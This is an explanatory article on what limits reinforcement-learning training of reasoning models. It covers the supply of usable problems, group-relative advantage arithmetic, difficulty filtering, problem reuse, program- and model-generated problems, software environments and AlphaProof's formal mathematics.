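# What limits progress in AI reasoning: the supply of problems, records of reasoning steps, and reward signals

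## How reasoning models are trained and what training uses up

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made the type well known. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports scores for o1 and OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students. On a single try, o1 got 79.2% of the answers right and GPT-4o got 9.3%.

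Much of the difference comes from a late stage of training in which the model attempts hard problems and earns a reward when it succeeds. This stage uses up computing power and problems, and it depends on scores that developers can trust. It may also benefit from process data, meaning records of the steps of good reasoning or labels that mark which steps are right. Researchers disagree about which of these inputs, if any, limits progress.

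### Three stages of training

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers train a network on a huge amount of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as highly intensive in both data and computing power. For example, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pre-training at 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one hour's work by one specialised processor. The result is called a base model, a term also used for any model before the reward training under discussion. Because the training text includes many textbooks and worked solutions, the base model can already solve some problems some of the time.

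Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers give the model problems with written solutions and train it to reproduce the solutions token by token. The method is the same as in pre-training, but the text is better chosen and there is far less of it. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek assembled 776,000 such examples to train a fairly small mathematical model.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers call the rewards verifiable when the score comes from a fixed check, such as whether an answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. *DeepSeekMath* reports that RL on about 144,000 questions, with a second trained model as the grader, raised its fine-tuned mathematical model's accuracy on a standard set of competition problems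 from 46.8% to 51.7%. The RL questions came from the fine-tuning set, so the model improved by attempting questions whose solutions it had already seen.

The order of supervised fine-tuning and RL can vary. DeepSeek alternated between them when training R1, and trained a related model, R1-Zero, without any supervised fine-tuning before RL.

Of the two later stages, fine-tuning can use a single good solution to a problem, but RL needs several attempts that differ in quality. Barber and Denain point out this need in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people who build or use training tasks. It comes from how RL updates the model.

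### One problem, sixteen attempts

DeepSeek's published training examples include a competition problem that reduces, after some algebra, to finding the one positive integer *n* for which *n*⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The answer is 12, since 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 = 145². Suppose a model is given this problem during RL.

The model first writes 16 separate attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Some find the right factorisation, some make arithmetic mistakes, and some continue until they reach the length limit. Suppose four of them end with the answer 12.

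Next, a grader compares each final answer with the stored reference answer and scores it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning steps that led to it.

The third step turns scores into instructions for change. A raw score is a poor guide, since a 1 means little on a problem that the model always solves and a great deal on one that it almost never solves. So the method compares each attempt with its fellows:

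A = r − m, where m = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆) / 16

Here r is the reward of one attempt, r₁ to r₁₆ are the rewards of all 16 attempts at the same problem, m is their mean, and A is the *advantage*, the amount by which the attempt's reward is above or below the mean. With four successes the mean is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Group mean | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
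|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | 0.94 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

Finally, the update adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It makes every token in an attempt slightly more likely in the same context if the attempt's advantage is positive, and slightly less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. DeepSeek's version also caps how far one update can shift the probabilities and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

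*DeepSeekMath* introduced this scheme under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization. The previous standard method trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt would score. Using the group mean instead removes the need for that network but requires some extra attempts.

The update gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. An attempt that guesses the right answer after muddled working is therefore rewarded as much as a clean derivation, and a sound derivation with a slip in its last line is penalized as much as nonsense. The effect of lucky guesses should average out over many problems, because good working leads to right answers more often than bad working does, but this takes many attempts.

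The first and last rows of the table show the other property. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, although the developer has paid for every token. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU hours, got better final results when such groups were dropped from the calculation. Training can also use a problem up. As the model improves, a problem it once solved in 4 of 16 attempts is solved in 15, and eventually in all 16, at which point it gives no signal.

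The original formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. This inflates advantages in nearly unanimous groups. A lone success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of nearly 4, while a success in an evenly split group gets about 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias and drops the division, which leaves the plain formula above. The choice seems to matter little in practice. Khatri and colleagues tried dividing by the standard deviation of each group, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all, and the three performed about equally well.

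A training step handles many problems at once. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts. Over 10,400 steps, that makes roughly 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

### Where the three inputs enter

Each training step starts with a problem, and the rest of the step can work only if the current model solves that problem on some attempts and fails on others.

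The reward is the score the grader gives an attempt. In the example, the grader is a few lines of code and one stored number. Other tasks need more, such as those Barber and Denain describe, in which the model must repair a fault in a software project and the grader then runs the project's tests. The tools, files or simulated software the model works in during such a task make up its *environment*. The grader's score is the only information about success that the training step uses. If the grader gives a 1 to a wrong attempt, the update strengthens whatever produced that attempt.

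The example uses no process data, which is part of what researchers argue about. Such data can be used before the training step, as worked solutions for fine-tuning that shape how the model attempts problems, or during scoring, if the grader rates each line of working as well as the result. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this kind of process reward, on the grounds that a single score at the end might not guide the model well enough in complex mathematics.

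The inputs also depend on each other. Although there are plenty of theorems to prove, DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training problems because their correctness is hard to determine. The difficulty of grading proofs therefore narrowed the set of training problems.

### What makes an input a binding limit

An input is a *binding limit* when a small increase in it, with all other inputs held fixed, would noticeably speed up progress. An input can be indispensable without being a binding limit. For example, the training step requires a grader, but a laboratory whose grader already handles all its problems gains nothing from a second one.

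In an invented example, a laboratory can obtain 10,000 new problems a month that its model solves some of the time. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem on each visit and solves it every time after five visits, so the month's supply allows 800,000 useful attempts. The laboratory has enough processors for 1.6 million. Doubling the processors would allow 3.2 million attempts a month, but the model would learn no more, because the extra attempts would all go to problems it already solves every time. Doubling the problems instead would raise useful attempts to 1.6 million and double what the model learns. The processors would then be fully used, so computing power would become the limit and any further problems would have to wait.

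Price is no guide to which side of this a laboratory is on. Barber and Denain report that developers spend far less on tasks and environments than on computing power, and they still call the creation of good tasks a key bottleneck. Both statements can be true. (Some of their interviewees sell such tasks for a living, which is a reason for caution about the second.)

Real training is less rigid than the invented laboratory, because one input can partly substitute for another. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success only about 15% of the time, and otherwise the whole group is wasted. With 64 attempts, the chance rises to about 47%. Extra computing power therefore makes some otherwise unusable problems usable, though each success takes a lot of computation. As a result, a shortage of problems will usually reduce the return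 on computing power well before it stops progress.

In a controlled experiment on chess, improving the starting model for RL mattered most when computing power was scarce, and mattered less as the budget grew. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) took small models through all three training stages: pre-training on human games, fine-tuning on synthetic lines of analysis, and RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move of the solution was right. They looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget of computing power between pre-training and RL. When the budget was small, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pre-training, because a weak starting model gained too little from RL to make up for its weakness. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters (adjustable weights).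 The team had 156,000 puzzles and a perfect check on every move, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when problems or rewards run short.

### Why people asked what would run out first

RL was such a small part of training the first reasoning models that developers could make do with existing exam questions and programming contests. R1-Zero's RL took 101,000 GPU hours, less than 4% of the GPU hours DeepSeek had used to pre-train the underlying model.

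The RL stage then grew very quickly. Khatri and colleagues put the increase in RL computing power from o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold, and note a similar leap between two generations of xAI's Grok models. OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1. If RL starts at 4% of the cost of pre-training, one tenfold increase brings it to 40%, and a second brings it to 400%.

Growth of that kind increases demand for every other input, though not necessarily in proportion. Ten times the computing power could be used for ten times as many problems, more visits to each problem, or longer attempts. DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of R1-Zero's attempts late in the run, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Longer attempts use more computing power without requiring new problems, but they only help on problems that benefit from long reasoning.

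Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the R1 work, that they believed the key to drawing reasoning out of a pre-trained model was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. R1-Zero's results support this view, but DeepSeek's success with mathematics and code doesn't settle what other subjects need. In a 2025 analysis of how far reasoning training could scale, Epoch AI raised the concern that enough suitable problems might be hard to find, write or generate.

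## What makes a problem usable for training, and how many there are

Epoch AI was concerned about a shortage of *suitable* problems. Contest archives, textbooks and software repositories contain many problems, but a given model can learn from only some of them. Counting the supply therefore requires first defining what makes a problem suitable.

### The conditions a problem has to meet

A *usable problem* is one that a grader can score reliably and that the current model solves sometimes but not always. The training step needs both because it relies on trustworthy scores and on attempts that differ in quality.

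A set of usable problems will improve reasoning only if the problems differ enough that the model doesn't master them all at once. They must also require deliberation rather than recall, meaning that working through them carefully raises the chance of a right answer.

Because the definition refers to the current model, the same problem can be usable for a small model and worthless for a larger one.

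A question can be usable for training in the narrow sense without teaching a model to reason. One example is a question about the birth year of a minor eighteenth-century official. A grader can check the answer against a stored number, and a model that knows roughly when the man lived might guess right on one attempt in twenty, so RL would make the right year more likely. But the model would learn only a single fact, which fine-tuning could supply with one sentence, and it could not have worked out the year by thinking.

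A program can generate as many multiplications of two twelve-digit numbers as anyone wants. Working one out by hand takes many steps, and a model will often slip somewhere, so its pass rate (the share of its attempts that succeed) may be well above 0% and well below 100%. Practice may make the model more accurate over long working, but it would stop gaining long before the problems ran out, because it can already carry out the procedure for each step and the problems are all much alike.

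An unsolved conjecture requires deliberation and is unlike anything else in the collection, but it has no reference answer to compare attempts with, and the current model fails every attempt. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof, could grade the attempts, but the pass rate would still be zero. If a model found a proof on one attempt in fifty, the conjecture would become a usable problem.

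The grading condition alone can shrink a collection noticeably. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) started from 3,903 mathematics problems, already filtered from two open collections, Polaris-53K and AceReason-Math. Removing proofs, multiple-choice questions, malformed answers and problems that referred to missing figures left 3,509. A further filter kept only the 2,287 problems for which a generated solution agreed with the stored answer and came with a correctly formatted outline of the reasoning. The paper's own training method required the outline, so other developers could have kept more of the 3,509.

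### How difficulty affects what a model learns

The effect of difficulty follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and makes G independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1−p)^G, and all of them succeed with probability p^G. The group is useful in every other case, so:

P(useful group) = 1 − (1−p)^G − p^G

| Pass rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 512 attempts |
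|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 40% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 28% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 6% | 40% |

With 64 attempts per group, a problem with a 2% pass rate produces a useful group nearly three times out of four. A problem with a 0.1% pass rate does so about one time in sixteen, and the computing power used on the other fifteen groups is wasted.

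In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) multiply the same expression by G to get the average number of attempts that contribute to an update. For the 0.1% problem, that is about 4 of the 64. They estimate that a problem this hard may need 10,000 attempts or more before the update becomes stable. About ten of those 10,000 attempts would succeed.

The formula gives the chance of learning something from a group, but not how much. A rough measure of the amount is the average squared advantage, which is close to p(1−p) when the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.02 at 2%. An attempt at the harder problem therefore provides about one thirteenth as much signal on average, even though most groups of 64 attempts at it are useful.

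### Choosing problems by difficulty

Developers' rules of thumb fit this arithmetic quite well. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The looser rule is fairly noisy, because a model with a true pass rate of 1 in 128 on a task will fail all 128 trial attempts about 37% of the time.

A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, perhaps because its instructions omit something or its grader is broken. A founder of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that a task with a zero pass rate is acceptable only if another person has solved it without seeing the answer.

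At the easy end, one interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The model has less left to gain from such a task, and the same computing power can go to harder ones. Loss of signal can't be the reason, because groups of 16 or 64 attempts at the task are still almost always useful.

Published filters vary in where they draw the lines:

- *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) sorted the training problems of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, into seven levels by a small model's success rate. It then drew 500 from the level between 30% and 50%.
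- *SwS* (2025) kept problems with pass rates from 25% to 75%. Only about 35% of the problems that it had generated with another model fell in that range.
- Chen and colleagues trained on problems with pass rates between 5% and 70%.
- *SWE-Universe* (2026) applied the same idea to software repair, and removed tasks that the starting model found too easy or too hard before RL began.

Developers can also select problems during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that make a few trial attempts at each problem, then make the full number of attempts only on those of moderate difficulty. Other methods record past results on each problem and skip those where the model's attempts are likely to all succeed or all fail. A *curriculum* orders the problems from easy to hard, so that the model reaches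 the hard ones when it has some chance of solving them. Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on the most productive problems may weaken learning on rarer kinds.

A filter selects problems that are usable now but doesn't ensure that others will become usable later. This is why a researcher told Barber and Denain that a smooth spread of difficulty is a very important feature of an environment. Another interviewee described a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, in which the 0% tasks become learnable after some training. This depends on the tasks sharing skills, which interviewees also asked for.

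An invented example shows the value of a smooth spread of pass rates. Collection A has 1,000 problems at each of five pass rates: 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%. Collection B has 2,500 problems at 0.1% and 2,500 at 90%. With 16 attempts per problem, one pass through A gives about 2,800 useful groups, and one pass through B gives about 2,100. Suppose training then multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by ten on every problem. A still gives about 2,900 useful groups, because harder problems start to produce them as easier ones stop. B gives only about 770, and the model needs another large gain before the hard half of B produces many.

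Even A eventually yields fewer useful groups. After four such gains, it yields about 940, most of them from the problems that started at 0.1%.

Some experimental evidence supports mixing difficulties. *Learning from Less* (2026) trained models on counting problems for a fixed 300 steps, and small sets of mixed difficulty gave better results than large uniform ones. It reports a roughly fivefold gain in efficiency per problem. However, the large sets may have needed more than 300 steps to reach their best results.

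### Why the hardest problems stay out of reach

The invented example assumed that every problem gets easier at the same rate. This overstates how quickly the hard ones get easier, because the model gets almost no direct signal from them and has to improve on them through what it learns from other problems.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested whether more attempts would help. They used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 processor-hours in total, and their main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model. They sorted mathematics problems by how often the model solved them in 16 attempts. The easy set had pass rates between 30% and 60%, and the hard set had at most one success per problem.

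On the easy set, making more attempts per problem kept improving the final result, up to 512 attempts. On the hard set, 512 attempts per problem gave a worse final result than smaller numbers did. Cheng and colleagues explain that making many attempts uses much of the budget on problems the model never solves, while making fewer leaves room for more updates on problems it already sometimes solves.

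They also trained on problems that the model had failed in all 128 trial attempts. Larger groups increased the number of problems that the model could solve at least once in a few tries, but lowered its average score. Training on these problems alone made the model much worse at easier ones. Replacing half of them with easy problems largely prevented this decline, but made the model slightly worse on the hard problems.

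Another way to make hard problems usable is to change the model before RL starts. For problems with a pass rate below 5%, Chen and colleagues added more worked solutions to the fine-tuning data until the model succeeded often enough for RL. Their half-billion-parameter model reached 14.2% on held-out combinatorics and probability problems, compared with 5.6% for standard RL after fine-tuning on one solution per problem. Many of the extra solutions came from a much stronger model, which a developer working at the frontier doesn't have.

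A few successes don't guarantee learning either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identified hard problems on which the model sometimes succeeds but barely improves when trained by RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The paper ruled out the explanation that correct and incorrect attempts share important tokens, so that their updates cancel out, because the attempts were just as similar on hard problems that the model did learn.

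Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the work with a half-billion-parameter model and 1,023 problems from MATH. The model did improve on the problems labelled unlearnable, but slowly. Its average reward on them rose by 0.04 per 100 updates, against 0.11 on hard problems labelled learnable and 0.38 on easy ones. The effect seems real, but "unlearnable" overstates it. A pass rate between 0% and 100% is therefore a poor guide to how fast a model will learn from a problem.

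Chakma and colleagues also found that the label "hard" was unreliable. They applied it to problems with a pass rate of 10% or less, and compared the lists of hard problems from two separate measurements. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63–73% of the problems on either list were on both. They project that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem. Some problems had looked impossible only by chance. Of 218 that the procedure had excluded for earning no reward in training, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

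Measuring difficulty that carefully, at 242 attempts per problem, would take about 12 million attempts for 50,000 problems, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The figure comes from one small model and one threshold, but it suggests that ordinary filters discard a fair number of usable problems.

### How many problems there are

Published counts are easiest to find for mathematics. *Big-Math* (2025) describes an open collection that includes more than 120,000 harder problems, which the small model Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 40% of the time. According to the paper, this is ten times as many as in the next-largest collection suitable for RL at the time.

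*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that DeepScaleR, another open collection, contains 40,000 problems, and used 10,000 problems derived from it for training. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained on more than 50,000 mathematics problems from guru-RL-92k, a collection that also covers logic and science.

One of the clearer figures for agent tasks, in which a model works with tools over many steps, comes from the technical report on *GLM-5* (2026), an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Its developers collected reports of software faults and the code changes that fixed them, filtered the pairs, and built more than 10,000 environments that run code and check the result. The environments cover thousands of software projects in nine programming languages. Barber and Denain note that a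 coding environment usually holds just one task, so this probably means about 10,000 tasks. A simulated spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

| Collection or training run | Kind of problem | Distinct problems | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | Mathematics | about 144,000 | Questions used in RL |
| *Big-Math* | Mathematics | over 120,000 | Problems that a small model solves less than 40% of the time |
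| Polaris-53K | Mathematics | about 53,000 | The whole collection, going by its name |
| Tan and colleagues | Mathematics | over 50,000 | Problems left after removing duplicates and filtering by difficulty |
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | about 40,000 | The whole collection |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mathematics, code and others | at most 332,800 | Upper bound: 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps |
| *GLM-5* | Software tasks for agents | over 10,000 | Environments built from real faults |

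The rows can't be added up because many collections draw on the same contests, and two of the smaller experiments described above draw on the same MATH problems as DeepScaleR. Contests also add new problems slowly. The AIME now produces 30 problems a year, so the papers from 1983 to 2023 that DeepScaleR includes can contain at most about 1,200.

The difficulty figures also become outdated as models improve. Llama-3.1-8B is weak by current standards, and a stronger model would solve many of the 120,000 problems left in Big-Math after filtering on every attempt. Fewer problems are therefore usable for training a frontier model, but a small model's results are not enough to determine how many.

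However, the public counts probably understate what the largest laboratories hold, because developers also buy tasks from specialised companies, in a market that Barber and Denain describe as largely hidden from view. Software also offers much more raw material than contests do. *SWE-Universe* aims to build millions of environments from real software projects. In one of its experiments, RL on such tasks raised a model's score on a multilingual test of software repair from about 32% to 42%.

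### How far reuse stretches a collection

A model can train on the same problem repeatedly as long as it still fails some of the time, so it can go through a collection many times. Tan and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of how many times, using RL to train 63 models. Most belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, in seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models worked through the problems from easy to hard, with an outcome reward. The researchers measured success by the failure rate on 500 problems kept out of training.

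In the main experiments, the failure rate fell along a predictable curve as the number of training problems grew, and it fell faster for larger models. The fitted curves imply that doubling the number of problems cuts the failure rate by about 3% of its value for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 8–9% for the 72-billion-parameter model. These runs can't show whether the new problems or the longer training caused the improvement, because the two increased together.

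In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues fixed the total number of problem visits and varied the number of distinct problems. Some models trained on each problem once, and others trained on a smaller set up to 100 times. Each subset kept the same mix of difficulties. The final failure rate was about the same for anything up to 25 repeats, while 100 repeats led to overfitting, in which a model does worse on new problems because it has adapted too closely to the old ones. The runs lasted roughly 100 steps of 512 problems each, so 25 repeats means about 2,000 distinct problems, and 100 repeats means about 500.

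Cheng and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the number of distinct problems at the same computing budgets. With 6,000 problems, performance on held-out problems kept rising up to 512 attempts per problem. With 500 problems, it peaked at 256 attempts and was worse at 512. The agreement is encouraging, but the two results are not fully independent because both teams used Qwen2.5 models of about the same size and problems from the same source.

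The overfitting probably comes from memorization. After training on a problem enough times, a model can remember the answer, and a grader that checks only the final answer rewards this as much as working the problem out.

RL seems to tolerate more repetition than pre-training does. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that the best number of pre-training passes over a fixed amount of text fell from about 15 to 4 as models grew from 127 million to 2 billion parameters. One likely reason is that pre-training repeats the same tokens, while in RL the model writes new attempts each time it returns to a problem. But Tan and colleagues tested reuse only on models with 7 billion parameters, so if larger models also tolerate fewer repeats in RL, the figure of 25 will be too high for them.

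If the 25-repeat figure held generally, 50,000 problems would support 1.25 million visits, nearly four times as many as R1-Zero made in its whole run. But the 7-billion-parameter base model in Tan and colleagues' study still failed about 71% of the held-out problems after training on the full collection, so it was far from exhausting its problems. A model that already solves most of a collection would reach unanimous groups much sooner, and it would learn nothing from repeating those problems.

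Choosing which problems to repeat has mostly affected how quickly models improve. *Prompt replay* (2026) returned more often to problems with pass rates near 50%, and its models improved faster at first. With heavy reuse, they plateaued earlier and ended up performing about as well as models trained in the ordinary way. Models also learn more from each problem when they make more attempts per visit. Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts. Groups of 32 gave the lowest failure rate for a given number of problems, though smaller groups were more efficient when computing power was limited. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on a single example matched training on 7,500, which raises doubts about what such training adds to the model.

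Reusing problems in one subject also can't make up for a shortage in another. Tan and colleagues' models improved on mathematics tests they hadn't trained for, but their results on code and science barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. A laboratory short of software tasks would therefore gain little from another 50,000 competition mathematics problems.

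## Problems generated by programs and by models

Developers can supplement the problems people have written with ones generated by programs or language models. A language model can invent problems, translate them into another form or turn a piece of software into a task. These methods have produced far more problems than contests and textbooks contain, but they work best where a program can check the answer. The range of skills needed to solve the problems has also grown much more slowly than their number.

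### Programs that write endless problems

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 problem generators written by hand. Each covers a family of problems, such as sorting a list, completing a Sudoku grid or finding a function with a given derivative. A generator consists of a text template, a program that fills it with random values, and a program that checks the model's answer. A whole number sets the difficulty; for sorting, a higher number means a longer list.

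Many of the problem families come from programming contests. A contestant writes a program that solves the problem for any input. The model instead has to work out the answer for one input without running code, while the checker can run a program to get the right answer. Nobody needs a language model to sort lists without code, and Zeng and colleagues compare the exercises to teaching a pupil long multiplication when calculators exist.

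The software adjusts difficulty to the model's performance, separately for each family of problems. Training begins at level 0 in every family, and the software draws each new problem from a random level between a lower and an upper limit. Once the model has made enough attempts at the upper limit and got at least 90% of them right, the software raises that limit by one. When the range reaches a set width, the lower limit starts to rise too, so the model no longer practises the easiest levels. After 400 steps of training on 256 families, the upper limits ranged from 0 to 12, so a single setting would have suited few families.

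Fixed levels worked less well. In tests on sorting and multiplication with a 7-billion-parameter model, a family that stopped at level 1 soon became useless because the model solved every problem in it. Families that ran to level 20 or 100 from the start kept giving some signal, but a much smaller share of their problems had a suitable difficulty.

Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of families. They trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 families, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 families that none of the models had seen. All four models did better with each larger set. Since a single family can supply unlimited problems, the improvement must have come from variety.

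The comparison with existing data used ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had almost stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 GPU hours on the 400 families raised its average on six tests of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 percentage points. A separate team had continued training it on the old problems for 3,600 GPU hours, which raised the average by 0.49 points.

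This is good evidence that a model can learn all it can from one collection and still have plenty to learn from other problems. New human-written problems might also have helped, so it doesn't show that generated ones are better. A fairer comparison started from a model with no previous RL for reasoning and used the same training set-up for both sources. Training on the 400 families led to scores about 2 points higher than training on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems.

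Writing hundreds of generators by hand takes a lot of expert work. Zeng and colleagues tried using frontier models instead, but had trouble getting unambiguous instructions, varied problems and reliable checkers. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automated a narrower version of the job. It took 4,973 programming-contest problems that already had correct solutions and used a language model to write a random input generator for each. Several known solutions had to agree on the output for each input, and repeated runs at the same size had to give varied outputs. This yielded 2,739 families of problems.

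SCALER adjusts the difficulty of each family after every step:

new d = d + β(a − τ), kept between 0 and D

Here d is the current difficulty, a is the model's accuracy, τ is the target accuracy, β sets the speed of adjustment and D is the hardest level available. The rule lowers the difficulty again if the model gets worse. Training uses 64 problem families at a time and replaces a family when its difficulty stops rising, though that family may return later. The supply of instances is endless, but their difficulty is limited because the input has to fit in the prompt and the reference solution has to finish in time.

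On five tests of mathematics and general reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 35.9%. Training on the SCALER families of generated problems raised this to 54.3%, compared with 52.0% for 7,500 human-written problems from MATH and 51.1% for DeepMath-103K. The small MATH set therefore produced almost 90% of the gain that SCALER did. SCALER's advantage appeared late in training, when scores from the fixed collections had levelled off but scores from the generated families were still rising.

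### Tasks built from existing software

Public software projects can supply training tasks for agents, but only after someone gets each project running with the right libraries and working tests. In 2026, developers increasingly gave this setup work to other agents.

*GLM-5*'s developers reused real faults, but there are other ways to get tasks from a working project. SWE-smith, described in Zhang's *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026), changes working code until a test fails, which can produce hundreds of faults per project, each with a ready-made grader. Other systems set much longer tasks. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), the model has to rebuild a whole project from a written specification, without seeing the original code. In *ProgramGym* (2026), the task is to copy an existing program, and agents write tests that compare the behaviour of the copy and the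 original.

Automatic construction of environments has improved quickly. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that feeds information about each failed build back to the agent, which then tries again. Together with other changes, this raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2% and produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. In *EnvAgent* (2026), a specialised group of agents got an average of 43.5 out of 54 projects running, compared with 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code.

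The number of coding environments is already large. *Change2Task* (2026) cites 807,693 for SWE-Universe, about 80 times as many as *GLM-5* reports. It also says that another project, daVinci-Env, spent about $891,000 on 45,320 environments, or roughly $20 each. At that price, the cost of ordinary coding environments is unlikely to hold back a large laboratory.

But an environment can run and still be unusable as a problem. The KAT-Coder report warns that simple checks can accept environments in which the intended tests never run. Another system that Zhang describes, Endless Terminals, uses a frontier model to generate 16 solutions to each generated task and discards the task if all of them fail. This removes about half of the tasks that passed the building stage.

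That filter is a problem for developers at the frontier, because it also removes every sound task the best available model can't yet solve. Tasks based on real faults avoid this, since a programmer's fix proves that a solution exists.

### Mathematics translated for a proof checker

Mathematics has plenty of problems in ordinary language but far fewer in a form that a proof checker can read. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in the formal language Lean. To get more formal problems, Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, an average of around 80 versions per problem.

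Many translations are wrong, but a wrong translation is still a valid problem because it is either true or false. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove statements, and the checker verifies either result. Suppose a theorem holds for every positive whole number, but its translation accidentally includes zero, where it fails. The system can earn its reward by giving zero as a counterexample, though it learns much less than it would have from the original theorem.

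The main RL stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI processor). The share of statements that AlphaProof had proved or disproved rose steadily, until only a fraction of the 80 million remained undecided at the end of this single run.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants of the problem it is attempting, including simplified and more general versions. It trains on these variants by RL, again with the proof checker as grader, and keeps trying the original.

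| Average computing power per problem | Method | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Fifty TPU-days is 100 times the computation of 12 TPU-hours, so the table can't separate the benefit of variants from the benefit of extra computation. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of training on variants of that problem.

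AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. On past Olympiad problems, it solved 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Training on a huge supply of problem statements evidently didn't make it equally good at every subject. Hubert and colleagues add that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research mathematics also requires new ones.

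### Models that set their own problems

AlphaProof still started from a million human-written problems, but Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two methods from 2025, use none. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), they start from a single base model, which both generates the problems and learns to solve them.

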